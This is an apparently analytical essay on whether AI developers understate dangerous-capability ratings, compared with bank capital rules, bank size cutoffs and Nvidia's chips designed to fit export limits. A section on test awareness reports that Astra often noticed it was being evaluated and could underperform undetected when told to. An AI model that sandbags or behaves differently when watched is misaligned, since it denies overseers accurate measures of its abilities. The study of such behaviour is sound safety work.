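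Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, calls its tiers critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

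The table compares these arrangements with a bank's internal model.

| Step | Bank under Basel II | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The Basel Committee writes the formula | The developer writes the tier |
| Measuring | The bank estimates risk from its own data | The developer picks the tests and decides how hard to push the model |
| Approving | The supervisor approves the bank's model before use | The developer's leadership accepts the result, sometimes with outside testers' advice |
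| Acting on the result | The formula gives an amount of capital | The developer decides which safeguards are enough |
| Checking later | The bank compares estimates with defaults and trading losses | Nobody routinely compares ratings with later events |

The tiers are also much coarser than a bank's risk estimates, so a slightly lower test score helps a developer only when the model is close to a tier's threshold. Most models probably aren't, so developers should rarely be tempted to understate a result.

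### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a model near the boundary of a tier. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

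OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in detail the further testing that followed.

ExploitBench, an automated test, measured how far Astra could turn each of 41 known flaws in a browser component into a working attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because the model might have learned about old flaws during training, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that version and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

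OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also needed no more than 12 hours to find a way to take control of the operating system.

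Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The evidence alone did not settle whether the model was Critical. OpenAI's own experts had shown success against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and the first condition requires "many" such systems without giving a number. A company that wanted the lower rating could have emphasised Irregular's result or asked for more targets. OpenAI instead declared the model Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

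The rating led to a two-week pause in some training and a longer delay to OpenAI's largest planned run, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. The longer delay was also partly due to a recent test in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools, and it estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

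Still, OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. The Critical rating did not stop the release, which makes an honest rating easier to give. Such a rating may even help sell a model, since it is a sign to customers and investors that the model is unusually capable. The Astra case is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a rating that requires a few weeks' delay and some computing power, but weaker evidence of what it would do if the rating meant a year's delay.

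Developers have accepted higher tiers on uncertain evidence. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might soon reach the High tier in biology, and gave ChatGPT Agent that rating a month later. By December 2025 it was planning as though every new model could be High in cybersecurity. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution, saying it had not established that the model needed them. These companies treat doubt as a reason to move up a tier, whereas banks that were short of capital tended to resolve doubt in favor of lower risk weights.

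### Choices that can move a score

The bank studies found that ordinary modelling choices, such as how many years of data to use, could change reported risk a good deal. Capability tests involve similar choices, including how to count questions the model refuses to answer. Astra's safety training makes it refuse many questions about dangerous biology, but a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

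On one 60-question biology test, OpenAI used a mark of 80% as a sign that a model might be in its High tier. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, but its score was 90% with every refusal counted as a success. OpenAI used the 90% score, which put Astra over the mark on three of the company's four tests for the High tier instead of two. The company then treated the model as High.

A developer also decides how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, for instance by giving it better tools or more time. OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound", since more effort might reveal more. Anthropic's original policy set this effort at 1% of computing power and required a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with general requirements, such as matching the effort it would expect from someone trying to misuse the model. Its reason,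 that specific methods go out of date, is plausible. But an outsider can check whether a company spent 1% of its computing power much more easily than whether it tried as hard as a hypothetical attacker. The Basel rules did include a specific requirement, that banks use a year of market data.

The developer also chooses the tests and the pass marks. OpenAI had three tests for the Critical tier in biology, and while assessing Astra it retired two of them and added three new ones. It set the marks for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. Astra scored below the marks on all four tests then in use. It came closest on the test OpenAI had kept, scoring 0.53 against a provisional mark of 0.60. No outside rule sets that mark, and Astra would have exceeded a mark of 0.50.

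The tests OpenAI retired led to the same conclusion about Astra as their replacements. Astra scored 0% on one retired test, which had a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, which had a threshold of 90%. OpenAI had also started work on the replacements before it began testing Astra. It published the old results alongside the new ones, so outsiders can rule out the possibility that it switched tests to get a different result. They could not rule this out if a developer retired a test without publishing a last result.

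Developers have taken advantage of choices like these when they wanted high scores. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true level.

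A company that wanted a low score could likewise test many versions of a model for a dangerous ability and report the lowest score. This would be like a bank buying the securities that happened to look least volatile. OpenAI did the opposite in two of its published Astra results. On ExploitBench, it credited the model with the most it achieved on each flaw across five attempts, and on one biology test it reported the higher of two versions' scores. The Arena study shows that developers will select favorable results when a score matters commercially, but it doesn't show that they have done so on safety tests.

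### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas studying a loan doesn't change whether it defaults. Apollo Research, a safety lab that had three days to examine Astra, searched the model's written reasoning for references to being tested. It found them in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the highest. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 28% at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and the testing time was so short. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its own assessment the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

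Apollo was studying how the model chooses to behave, whereas most capability tiers depend on what it is able to do. A model's awareness of a test undermines a capability result only if the model does worse than it could. Models can underperform, and OpenAI found that Astra could do so undetected when told to. Like the banks' winner's curse, this could make the measured risk too low without any dishonesty. The low rating would be gaming by the developer only if the developer suspected the problem and relied on the score anyway.

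### Changing what a tier requires

A bank that wants to hold less capital can't change the 8% ratio, so it has to lower its risk weights. An AI developer can instead keep a model's rating and weaken the safeguards that the rating requires. If it can make a tier less demanding this way, it has less reason to distort the test. An outsider would therefore want to check both the ratings and any changes to the safeguards.

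The Basel Committee has produced three accords since 1988, while Anthropic published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026. The largest change came in February 2026. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Version 2.2, from 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

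Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument may be right, but any firm could make it about any burdensome rule its competitors don't follow, and banks have often made it about capital requirements. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

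A smaller change came at a more awkward time. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under ASL-3. Anthropic said that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not affect the risk much. That could be true, and the company recorded the change publicly. But the security standard applied to Opus 4 was less demanding than it would have been two weeks earlier.

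The threshold for automated research is harder to interpret. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally improve models by a factor of 9 in a year, the speed has doubled when the factor is 81.

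In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. This made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic argued that a steady trend gives no strong grounds to expect an acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect.

If the aim was to avoid the threshold, the attempt soon failed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-sale filing of November 10 in which Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A company set on underreporting would be unlikely to volunteer that it had met the threshold, although firms also have legal reasons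 to disclose risks in a prospectus.

The distinction between the company and the model may affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report. It must get one if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. On that wording, a finding about future models does not by itself require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request one at any time.

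Some revisions have made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind's tracked levels start the process earlier, and its April 2026 update also raised the security standard for misuse risks. Anthropic gave the trust its power to request reviews in the same month. Frameworks written before anyone had seen the models they cover were bound to need correction, just as compute cutoffs need updating for drift. But each firm corrects its own framework and benefits if the correction is too generous.

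### What a study like the German one would need

Unlike loan defaults, catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for researchers to estimate their rate by counting them. Suppose a developer places a model below a tier, but the model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. There is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. To rule out a 1% annual rate with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 300 such models, each in use for a year without a catastrophe.

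Safeguards make it harder to check a model's capability rating against later outcomes. A bank's capital has little effect on whether its borrowers default, but a higher capability tier brings safeguards meant to prevent the harm that would test the rating. If a model rated Critical never causes serious harm, the rating may have been too high or the safeguards may have worked. Break-ins are common, so cybersecurity offers more events to study, but investigators would have to trace each one to a particular model and show that the model made a difference.

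A more practical approach would be to retest old models. If a developer rated a model below a tier and outsiders later got the dangerous ability out of that same model, the original rating was too low, and researchers could discover this without waiting for a disaster. They would need the model as it was on the date of the rating and a record of every test the developer ran, including unpublished ones. The record would need to show how much time and computing power went into each test, because a low score after three months of work is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability than a low score after a weekend.

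Separating gaming from honest error also requires a second estimate from someone with nothing at stake. The strongest German evidence came from firms that borrowed from two banks, only one of which could save capital by reporting a lower risk. A similar comparison exists for one test of Astra. OpenAI gave the model 322 questions on laboratory virology written by SecureBio, a nonprofit, and SecureBio ran the same test. Leaving out the questions the model refused, OpenAI's figures imply a score of about 60%, and SecureBio's result was 57.8%. OpenAI's figure was slightly higher, so there is no sign of underreporting. But both scores were far above the 31% mark, so OpenAI had nothing to gain by reporting a score a few points lower.

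The informative comparison would be between models close to a tier with expensive safeguards and models whose scores changed nothing. Suppose researchers had ten models of the first kind, each rated by its developer and by an independent tester. If the ratings differed only by chance, the developer's score would be equally likely to be the higher or the lower one. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the developer's score was lower for at least nine of the ten. Three developers that each release a few major models a year, most of them nowhere near the edge of a tier, would take years to produce ten such models.

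## Bank size cutoffs and year-end scores

Some bank rules scale gradually, but in the United States several costly duties begin all at once when a bank's total assets pass a fixed dollar amount, much as the EU's duties for AI developers begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Far more banks than AI models have come near such a cutoff, so economists can measure the response. Banks hold back just below the cutoffs, but most that get close eventually cross, and the cutoffs seem to restrain mainly banks that would otherwise be slightly larger.

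### What begins at each cutoff

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking law passed after the financial crisis, set cutoffs at $10 billion and $50 billion of assets. Congress loosened the rules in 2018, and from 2020 regulators replaced the $50 billion cutoff with higher ones.

| Total assets | Main duties that begin there |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | Examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a cap on debit-card fees and, until 2018, annual stress tests (estimates of the bank's losses in a severe recession) |
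| $50 billion, until 2019 | Stricter capital rules, requirements to hold assets the bank can sell quickly, tougher stress tests and a yearly plan for winding the bank up |
| $100 billion, from 2020 | A stress test by the supervisor every two years, and liquidity requirements |
| $250 billion, from 2020 | A supervisor's stress test every year, an extra leverage ratio and tighter liquidity rules |

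There are many lesser cutoffs too. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists several between $500 million and $5 billion.

Regulators measure bank size in different ways. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) reports that the stress-test rule used a bank's average assets over four quarters, while the consumer bureau's rule requires four consecutive quarters above $10 billion. The fee cap depends on assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank that ends December at $9.9 billion avoids the cap for another year even if it was above $10 billion in November.

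Old National had $9.65 billion of assets in 2013. It expected to stay under $10 billion until the end of that year and pass it in the first half of 2014, with its purchase of another bank due to close in the first quarter, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks' $10 billion question*. The cap takes effect in the July after the year-end measurement, so crossing in January instead of December postpones it by a year.

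### Counting the banks below the line

*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compared banks' quarterly assets in the roughly five years before and after Dodd-Frank. Among observations between $9 billion and $11 billion, 48% were below $10 billion before the Act and 77% after it. Nothing similar happened between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion. The share of banks just under $10 billion that crossed that threshold and stayed above it for a year also fell, from 15% to 7%.

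The best evidence that the cutoffs caused the bunching is that it shifted when regulators moved them. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) found less bunching below $50 billion once that cutoff was gone, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Pandemic deposits and inflation also enlarged banks' balance sheets in those years, which may explain some of the extra crossings but would not explain the new bunching.

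Researchers can estimate what a rule costs banks from how many stay just below its cutoff, a method called bunching estimation. Alvero and colleagues first estimate how many banks of each size there would be without the cutoff. Bank sizes closely follow a power law, in which the number of banks falls by a steady proportion each time size doubles, so they fit that curve and extend it across the cutoff. The data show more banks than the curve just below $10 billion and fewer just above. For every 100 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion, there were 109 between $10 billion and $11 billion before Dodd-Frank and 42 afterwards. They found no excess at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new duties began.

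The size of the excess indicates how large a bank could have wanted to be and still preferred to shrink. (The method allows for some blur, since deposits come and go and no bank can hold its assets at exactly $9.99 billion.) For the $10 billion cutoff, the answer is about $11 billion. A bank with that preferred size is indifferent between shrinking and complying, so the profit it would lose by shrinking equals the cost of the rules. If M is its preferred size, T is the cutoff and d = ln(M ÷ T), then

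cost as a share of annual profit = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

With M at $11 billion and T at $10 billion, d is 0.095 and the cost is 0.43% of profit. The published estimate, which uses an unrounded M, is 0.41%. The $50 billion cutoff adds another 0.11%.

In the model, a bank can give up 9% of its assets and lose less than half a percent of its profit. The bank has to pay more for funding as it grows, so the last loans it makes add little to profit, and it loses the least by giving those up.

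Banks report much higher costs in surveys. Alvero and colleagues cite one survey that put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 9.9% of profits and another at 1.8%. The surveys cover the whole Act, not just the jump in costs at one cutoff, which may account for part of the difference. But if the jump at $10 billion were 9.9% of profits, the formula implies that banks with a preferred size of up to $17 billion would be staying below the cutoff, and the data show far too few banks clustered there for that to be true.

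### The debit-card fee cap

When a customer pays by debit card, the shop pays a fee to the bank that issued the card. The Durbin Amendment, part of Dodd-Frank, limits the fee to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase if the bank has at least $10 billion of assets. That is about half the previous average, according to Liberty Street Economics. On a $40 purchase, the bank now gets 23 cents, roughly 23 cents less than before.

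This makes the 0.41% estimate look low for some banks. Alvero and colleagues put average profits at 1.6% of assets, so a $10 billion bank earns about $160 million a year, and 0.41% of that is roughly $660,000. At 23 cents a purchase, the fee cap alone would cost the bank that much on just under 3 million purchases, which 12,000 customers would make in a year if each used the card 20 times a month. A $10 billion bank that mainly serves households would normally have far more customers than that. It could recover some of the money by charging them more for their accounts, and the estimate is an average that includes banks with little card business. The estimate may still be inaccurate, because the model assumes that banks choose their size freely, whereas a growing bank is often only deciding when to cross $10 billion.

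A company that isn't a bank can also benefit from the exemption. A financial technology firm supplies the app and the brand, a bank with less than $10 billion of assets issues the card, and the two share the uncapped fee. The law professor Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, describes such partnerships as designed largely to avoid the cutoff. The cap depends on the issuing bank's assets rather than the number of cards it issues, so a small bank can issue cards for a very large business. The bank can then recover much of the value it gives up by staying small, because the fees come from card business that doesn't count toward the cutoff.

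A banking group can't get the same result by splitting itself into several $9 billion banks, since the rules count the whole group.

### Slowing down, then jumping over

Between mid-2010 and the end of 2024, 61 banks grew from below $10 billion in assets to above it, and four of them passed $50 billion (Marsh and Jacobs, 2026, *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*). The median bank among the other 57 grew by 9.9% a year, but only 4.6% after adjusting for acquisitions. Banks that stayed below $10 billion grew by 4.9% a year, or 4.3% after the same adjustment. The difference in growth between the two groups came mainly from mergers.

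Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks took in deposits more slowly as they approached $10 billion, and later crossed it quickly by buying another bank. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Much of the compliance cost is fixed, so a bank that has to bear it would rather be at $14 billion than $10.1 billion.

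The cutoff may have made these banks riskier. Ballew and colleagues found that the banks acquired larger and riskier targets, and earned a lower return on their assets while they waited. The effect on borrowers is less clear. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found slower loan growth just below the cutoffs. Ballew and colleagues found that banks limited their securities holdings instead, and that their small-business lending did not change relative to other banks.

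### A score that depends on one day

The largest international banks face another set of cutoffs, based on a score regulators give each bank for how much damage its failure could do to the financial system. The Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017) notes that size is only one of five equally weighted parts. The others are links with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, complexity and business across borders. For each part, regulators express the bank's share of a world total in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 2% of the total on every measure scores 200.

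The scores fall into buckets. A score from 130 to 229 adds 1% of risk-weighted assets to the bank's capital requirement, the next bucket starts at 230 and adds 1.5%, and higher buckets add more. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 235 would need $5 billion less capital if it lowered its score to 229.

Regulators have traditionally based most of the score on the bank's position at the end of the year. The bank could let some short-term loans to other financial firms lapse in late December and make new ones in January. Briefly lowering a measure around its reporting date is called *window dressing*. Economists at the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve have found such year-end dips at euro-area and American banks, and the leverage ratio has produced similar dips at quarter-ends. A bank that window-dresses its year-end score gives up a few days of business,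 whereas the bank that stayed at $9.9 billion gave up business for as long as it stayed there.

A bank can also lower its score by changing how it counts its assets. In January 2025, two groups of investigative journalists reported that a whistleblower had told JP Morgan board members that the bank was misreporting its trading assets. GlobalCapital's *Why Wall Street banks breaking capital rules is everyone's problem*, by a reporter from one of those groups, explains that the issue was *netting*, or subtracting bets on falling prices from bets on rising ones. With netting, a bank with $100 billion in bets on rising prices and $90 billion in bets on falling prices would report $10 billion. The Basel Committee wants banks to report the full $100 billion, because the two sides may not offset each other in a crisis. The article describes the figure as information about a bank's complexity, which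 matches the complexity part of the systemic score, not risk weights.

JP Morgan said it complied with all capital rules and that its method was transparent to regulators. Another banker told the journalists that other big American banks did the same with the Federal Reserve's tacit consent. The Fed declined to clarify its position, so it is unclear whether this was avoidance or evasion. According to a source quoted in the article, Europe's banking authority had found some European banks netting, and its updated instructions forbid the practice.

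Training compute is much harder to window-dress because it is a running total, so operations a developer performs in March still count in December. A revenue cutoff like California's covers a whole calendar year, so a developer could at most push some December sales into January. For compute, a more serious worry is how developers count it. Like a bank that nets its trades, a developer may have a defensible reading of the rule that gives a lower number.

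### Whether size is worth measuring

Zywicki argues that fixed cutoffs are a poor way to regulate banks because they encourage mergers and lobbying and often have no stated reason for their level. For example, the Durbin Amendment's sponsor first proposed a cutoff of $1 billion, and Congress raised it to $10 billion to reduce the number of banks affected. Zywicki's publisher, the International Center for Law & Economics, takes money from companies with interests on both sides of its arguments.

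The paper overstates the cost of crossing $50 billion by putting it at $4.16 million a year. Alvero and colleagues calculated that figure for both cutoffs together, and the $50 billion cutoff accounts for only about a fifth of it. Zywicki also says their estimates leave out income lost to the fee cap. But Alvero and colleagues infer the cost from banks' behavior, so in principle it includes whatever made banks stay below a cutoff, including lost fees.

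The bank failures of March 2023 are Zywicki's strongest evidence. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed because their depositors were concentrated and could leave quickly, a risk that total assets barely measure. But the failures also count against raising the cutoffs. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion of assets, was below the $250 billion cutoff at which stricter rules had applied since 2020, but the original $50 billion cutoff, though crude, would have covered it.

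Zywicki would rather have supervisors look at several signs of risk, such as funding and complexity. The systemic score already combines several measures, and each one is another figure a bank can adjust in December. Total assets are a cruder measure but harder to change for a day without anyone noticing.

There is also a good reason to spare small banks. The Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored* notes that they are easier to supervise because they usually have simpler businesses and local branches. It adds that a small bank may be more likely to fail because its loans are often concentrated. But its failure does less harm to others, and fixed costs burden it more. Liberty Street Economics suggests that bunching could be useful at higher cutoffs if regulators want to discourage banks from becoming too big to fail.

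Fixed dollar cutoffs also go out of date, because inflation pushes banks above them that nobody meant to cover. Zywicki counts about 78 banks above $10 billion when Dodd-Frank became law and about 130 now, of which roughly 24 would be below the cutoff if it had risen with inflation. In December 2026 the Federal Reserve was drafting a proposal to adjust its fixed-dollar cutoffs every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). As spending on training grows, a compute cutoff can also cover more than anyone intended, in addition to having the opposite problem of drift.

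### Looking for bunching among AI models

The Cleveland Fed did not test the $700 billion cutoff, the highest in the current American system, because only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion of assets. A test of the EU's compute cutoff would face the same problem. It would need the training compute of every model near 10²⁵ FLOP, both above and below, and a good estimate of how many models of each size developers would have trained without the rule. It would also need comparison points where no duties begin, such as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just as the bank studies used $20 billion.

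Suppose developers trained 30 models a year between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only about 1.3 a year would land within 10% of the EU cutoff. If avoidance were as common as among banks, so that 77% of these models fell below the line instead of half, a researcher would need about 20 models, or 15 years of data, to have a good chance of detecting it. Counting models further from the line would add little information because, on the invented figures used earlier, only runs planned within 5% above the cutoff are worth shrinking. There would be one such run every three years.

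The estimate of what would have happened without the rule would also be weaker for AI. Bank sizes followed much the same curve for years before Dodd-Frank, so researchers had a stable baseline. Developers' compute use has grown so fast that a curve fitted to one year's models would be a poor guide to the next year's.

Secrecy also makes it hard to detect AI models clustering just below a cutoff. American banks file their balance sheets every quarter whether they are above or below a cutoff, while AI developers have to notify the European Commission only about models above its cutoff. Many developers publish no compute figure. An outsider's estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't show whether a model is within 10% of the cutoff, and even the 30% error that the Commission accepts in developers' own estimates would obscure clustering in that range.

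Developers' planning records would be more useful than a count of finished models for detecting threshold avoidance. If managers wrote in a memo that they had cut a training run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid the EU's duties, a regulator with access to the memo could establish their motive without statistics.

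## Chips designed to fit under export limits

The United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker, has openly designed products to fall below the limits, so its motive can be established without internal memos. Like the bank size cutoffs, the limits take effect all at once, but exceeding one can shut a chip out of a whole national market.

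### The first limits and the A800

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced two tests in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. The first test multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it was working on, and set a limit of 4,800.

The second test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share their results. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the limit as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions.

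Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both tests. For China, the company made the A800 and H800, versions that do the arithmetic used for AI just as fast but have slower links. The four chips compare as follows, according to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Link speed in GB/s (limit 600) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
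| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

Nvidia's H800 chip exceeded the processing limit more than threefold but needed no export licence, because the rule covered only chips that also met a threshold for link speed. Nvidia kept the chip's computing power and reduced its link speed to stay below that threshold. When a rule applies only to products that meet two tests, a seller can avoid it by failing whichever test requires the smaller sacrifice.

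The slower links made the chips somewhat worse for training, but engineers could work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023), which revised the first rule, says that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

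### Processing performance and density

The 2023 rule dropped the link test, as the National Law Review noted, and used two new measures:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The first is close to the old processing score. Companies had complained that the industry used the word "operations" inconsistently, so the Bureau defined the calculation more precisely. That left less room to argue about a chip's score, but it also let designers calculate exactly how much performance they could include while staying under the limit.

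The Bureau added density because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia had divided an H100, which scores 15,832 and has an area of 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips. Each would score 3,958, which is below 4,800, but would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would stay at 19.4.

For chips meant for data centres, the two measures together gave these results for exports to China:

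| Total processing performance | No licence or notice | Notice to the Bureau, which could object | Licence, normally refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

The A800 and H800 were now in the bottom row, so Nvidia designed another chip.

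### The H20's score

The H20's widely reported speed is 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score there is the same (296 × 8).

If the H20 has the same area as the H100, as is commonly reported, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is under the 3.2 allowed for its row of the table. A slightly faster chip of the same area, with a score of 2,400, would have fallen in the next row down, where any density above 1.6 required notice to the government.

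Nvidia could have tried to sell a faster chip in China. A chip of the same area with a score of 4,799 would have had a density of about 5.90, just inside the middle column, and Nvidia could have sold it there if the Bureau had raised no objection within 25 days. Instead it sold a chip about half as fast that needed no one's consent, which suggests that it valued certainty highly or expected the Bureau to object.

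### What the score left out

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing score, but Nvidia restored the full link speed of 900 GB/s because the rule no longer counted it. The H20 also had faster access to memory than the H100, at about 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350.

Neither version of the rule counted memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The 2022 link test expressly excluded traffic with "volatile memories", the kind an AI chip uses while it works. The 2023 formulas use only arithmetic speed and area.

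Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for running a language model because the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can be nearly a fifth faster for a single user. The H20's processor could handle more than 2,000 tokens a second, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

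That advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once, because it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. On the same rough figures, which ignore the memory taken up by the conversations, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at around 295. The H20 was also far behind the H100 for training, which involves heavy arithmetic on large batches of data.

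### The rules since 2025

The government responded to the H20 by dealing with Nvidia directly rather than writing another general formula. In April 2025, according to Nvidia's filing with investors, it told the company that it now needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that three months later the government assured Nvidia that sales could resume.

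The next change, in January 2026, eased the rules for much stronger chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the expectation of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's total processing performance is 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's. Introl, a data-centre services company, calculates a figure of 20,800 for the MI325X in its post *BIS Reverses Course*.

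The new terms relied less on a single number. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that exports to China had to stay below half of total US sales. Applicants also had to report link speed and memory bandwidth and explain any changes to a chip's specifications, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An applicant seeking to export the A800 would have had to explain its only important change, which was the one that removed it from the earlier rule.

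Few H200s reached China at first. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also restricting the trade, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). China had already been refusing most deliveries (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

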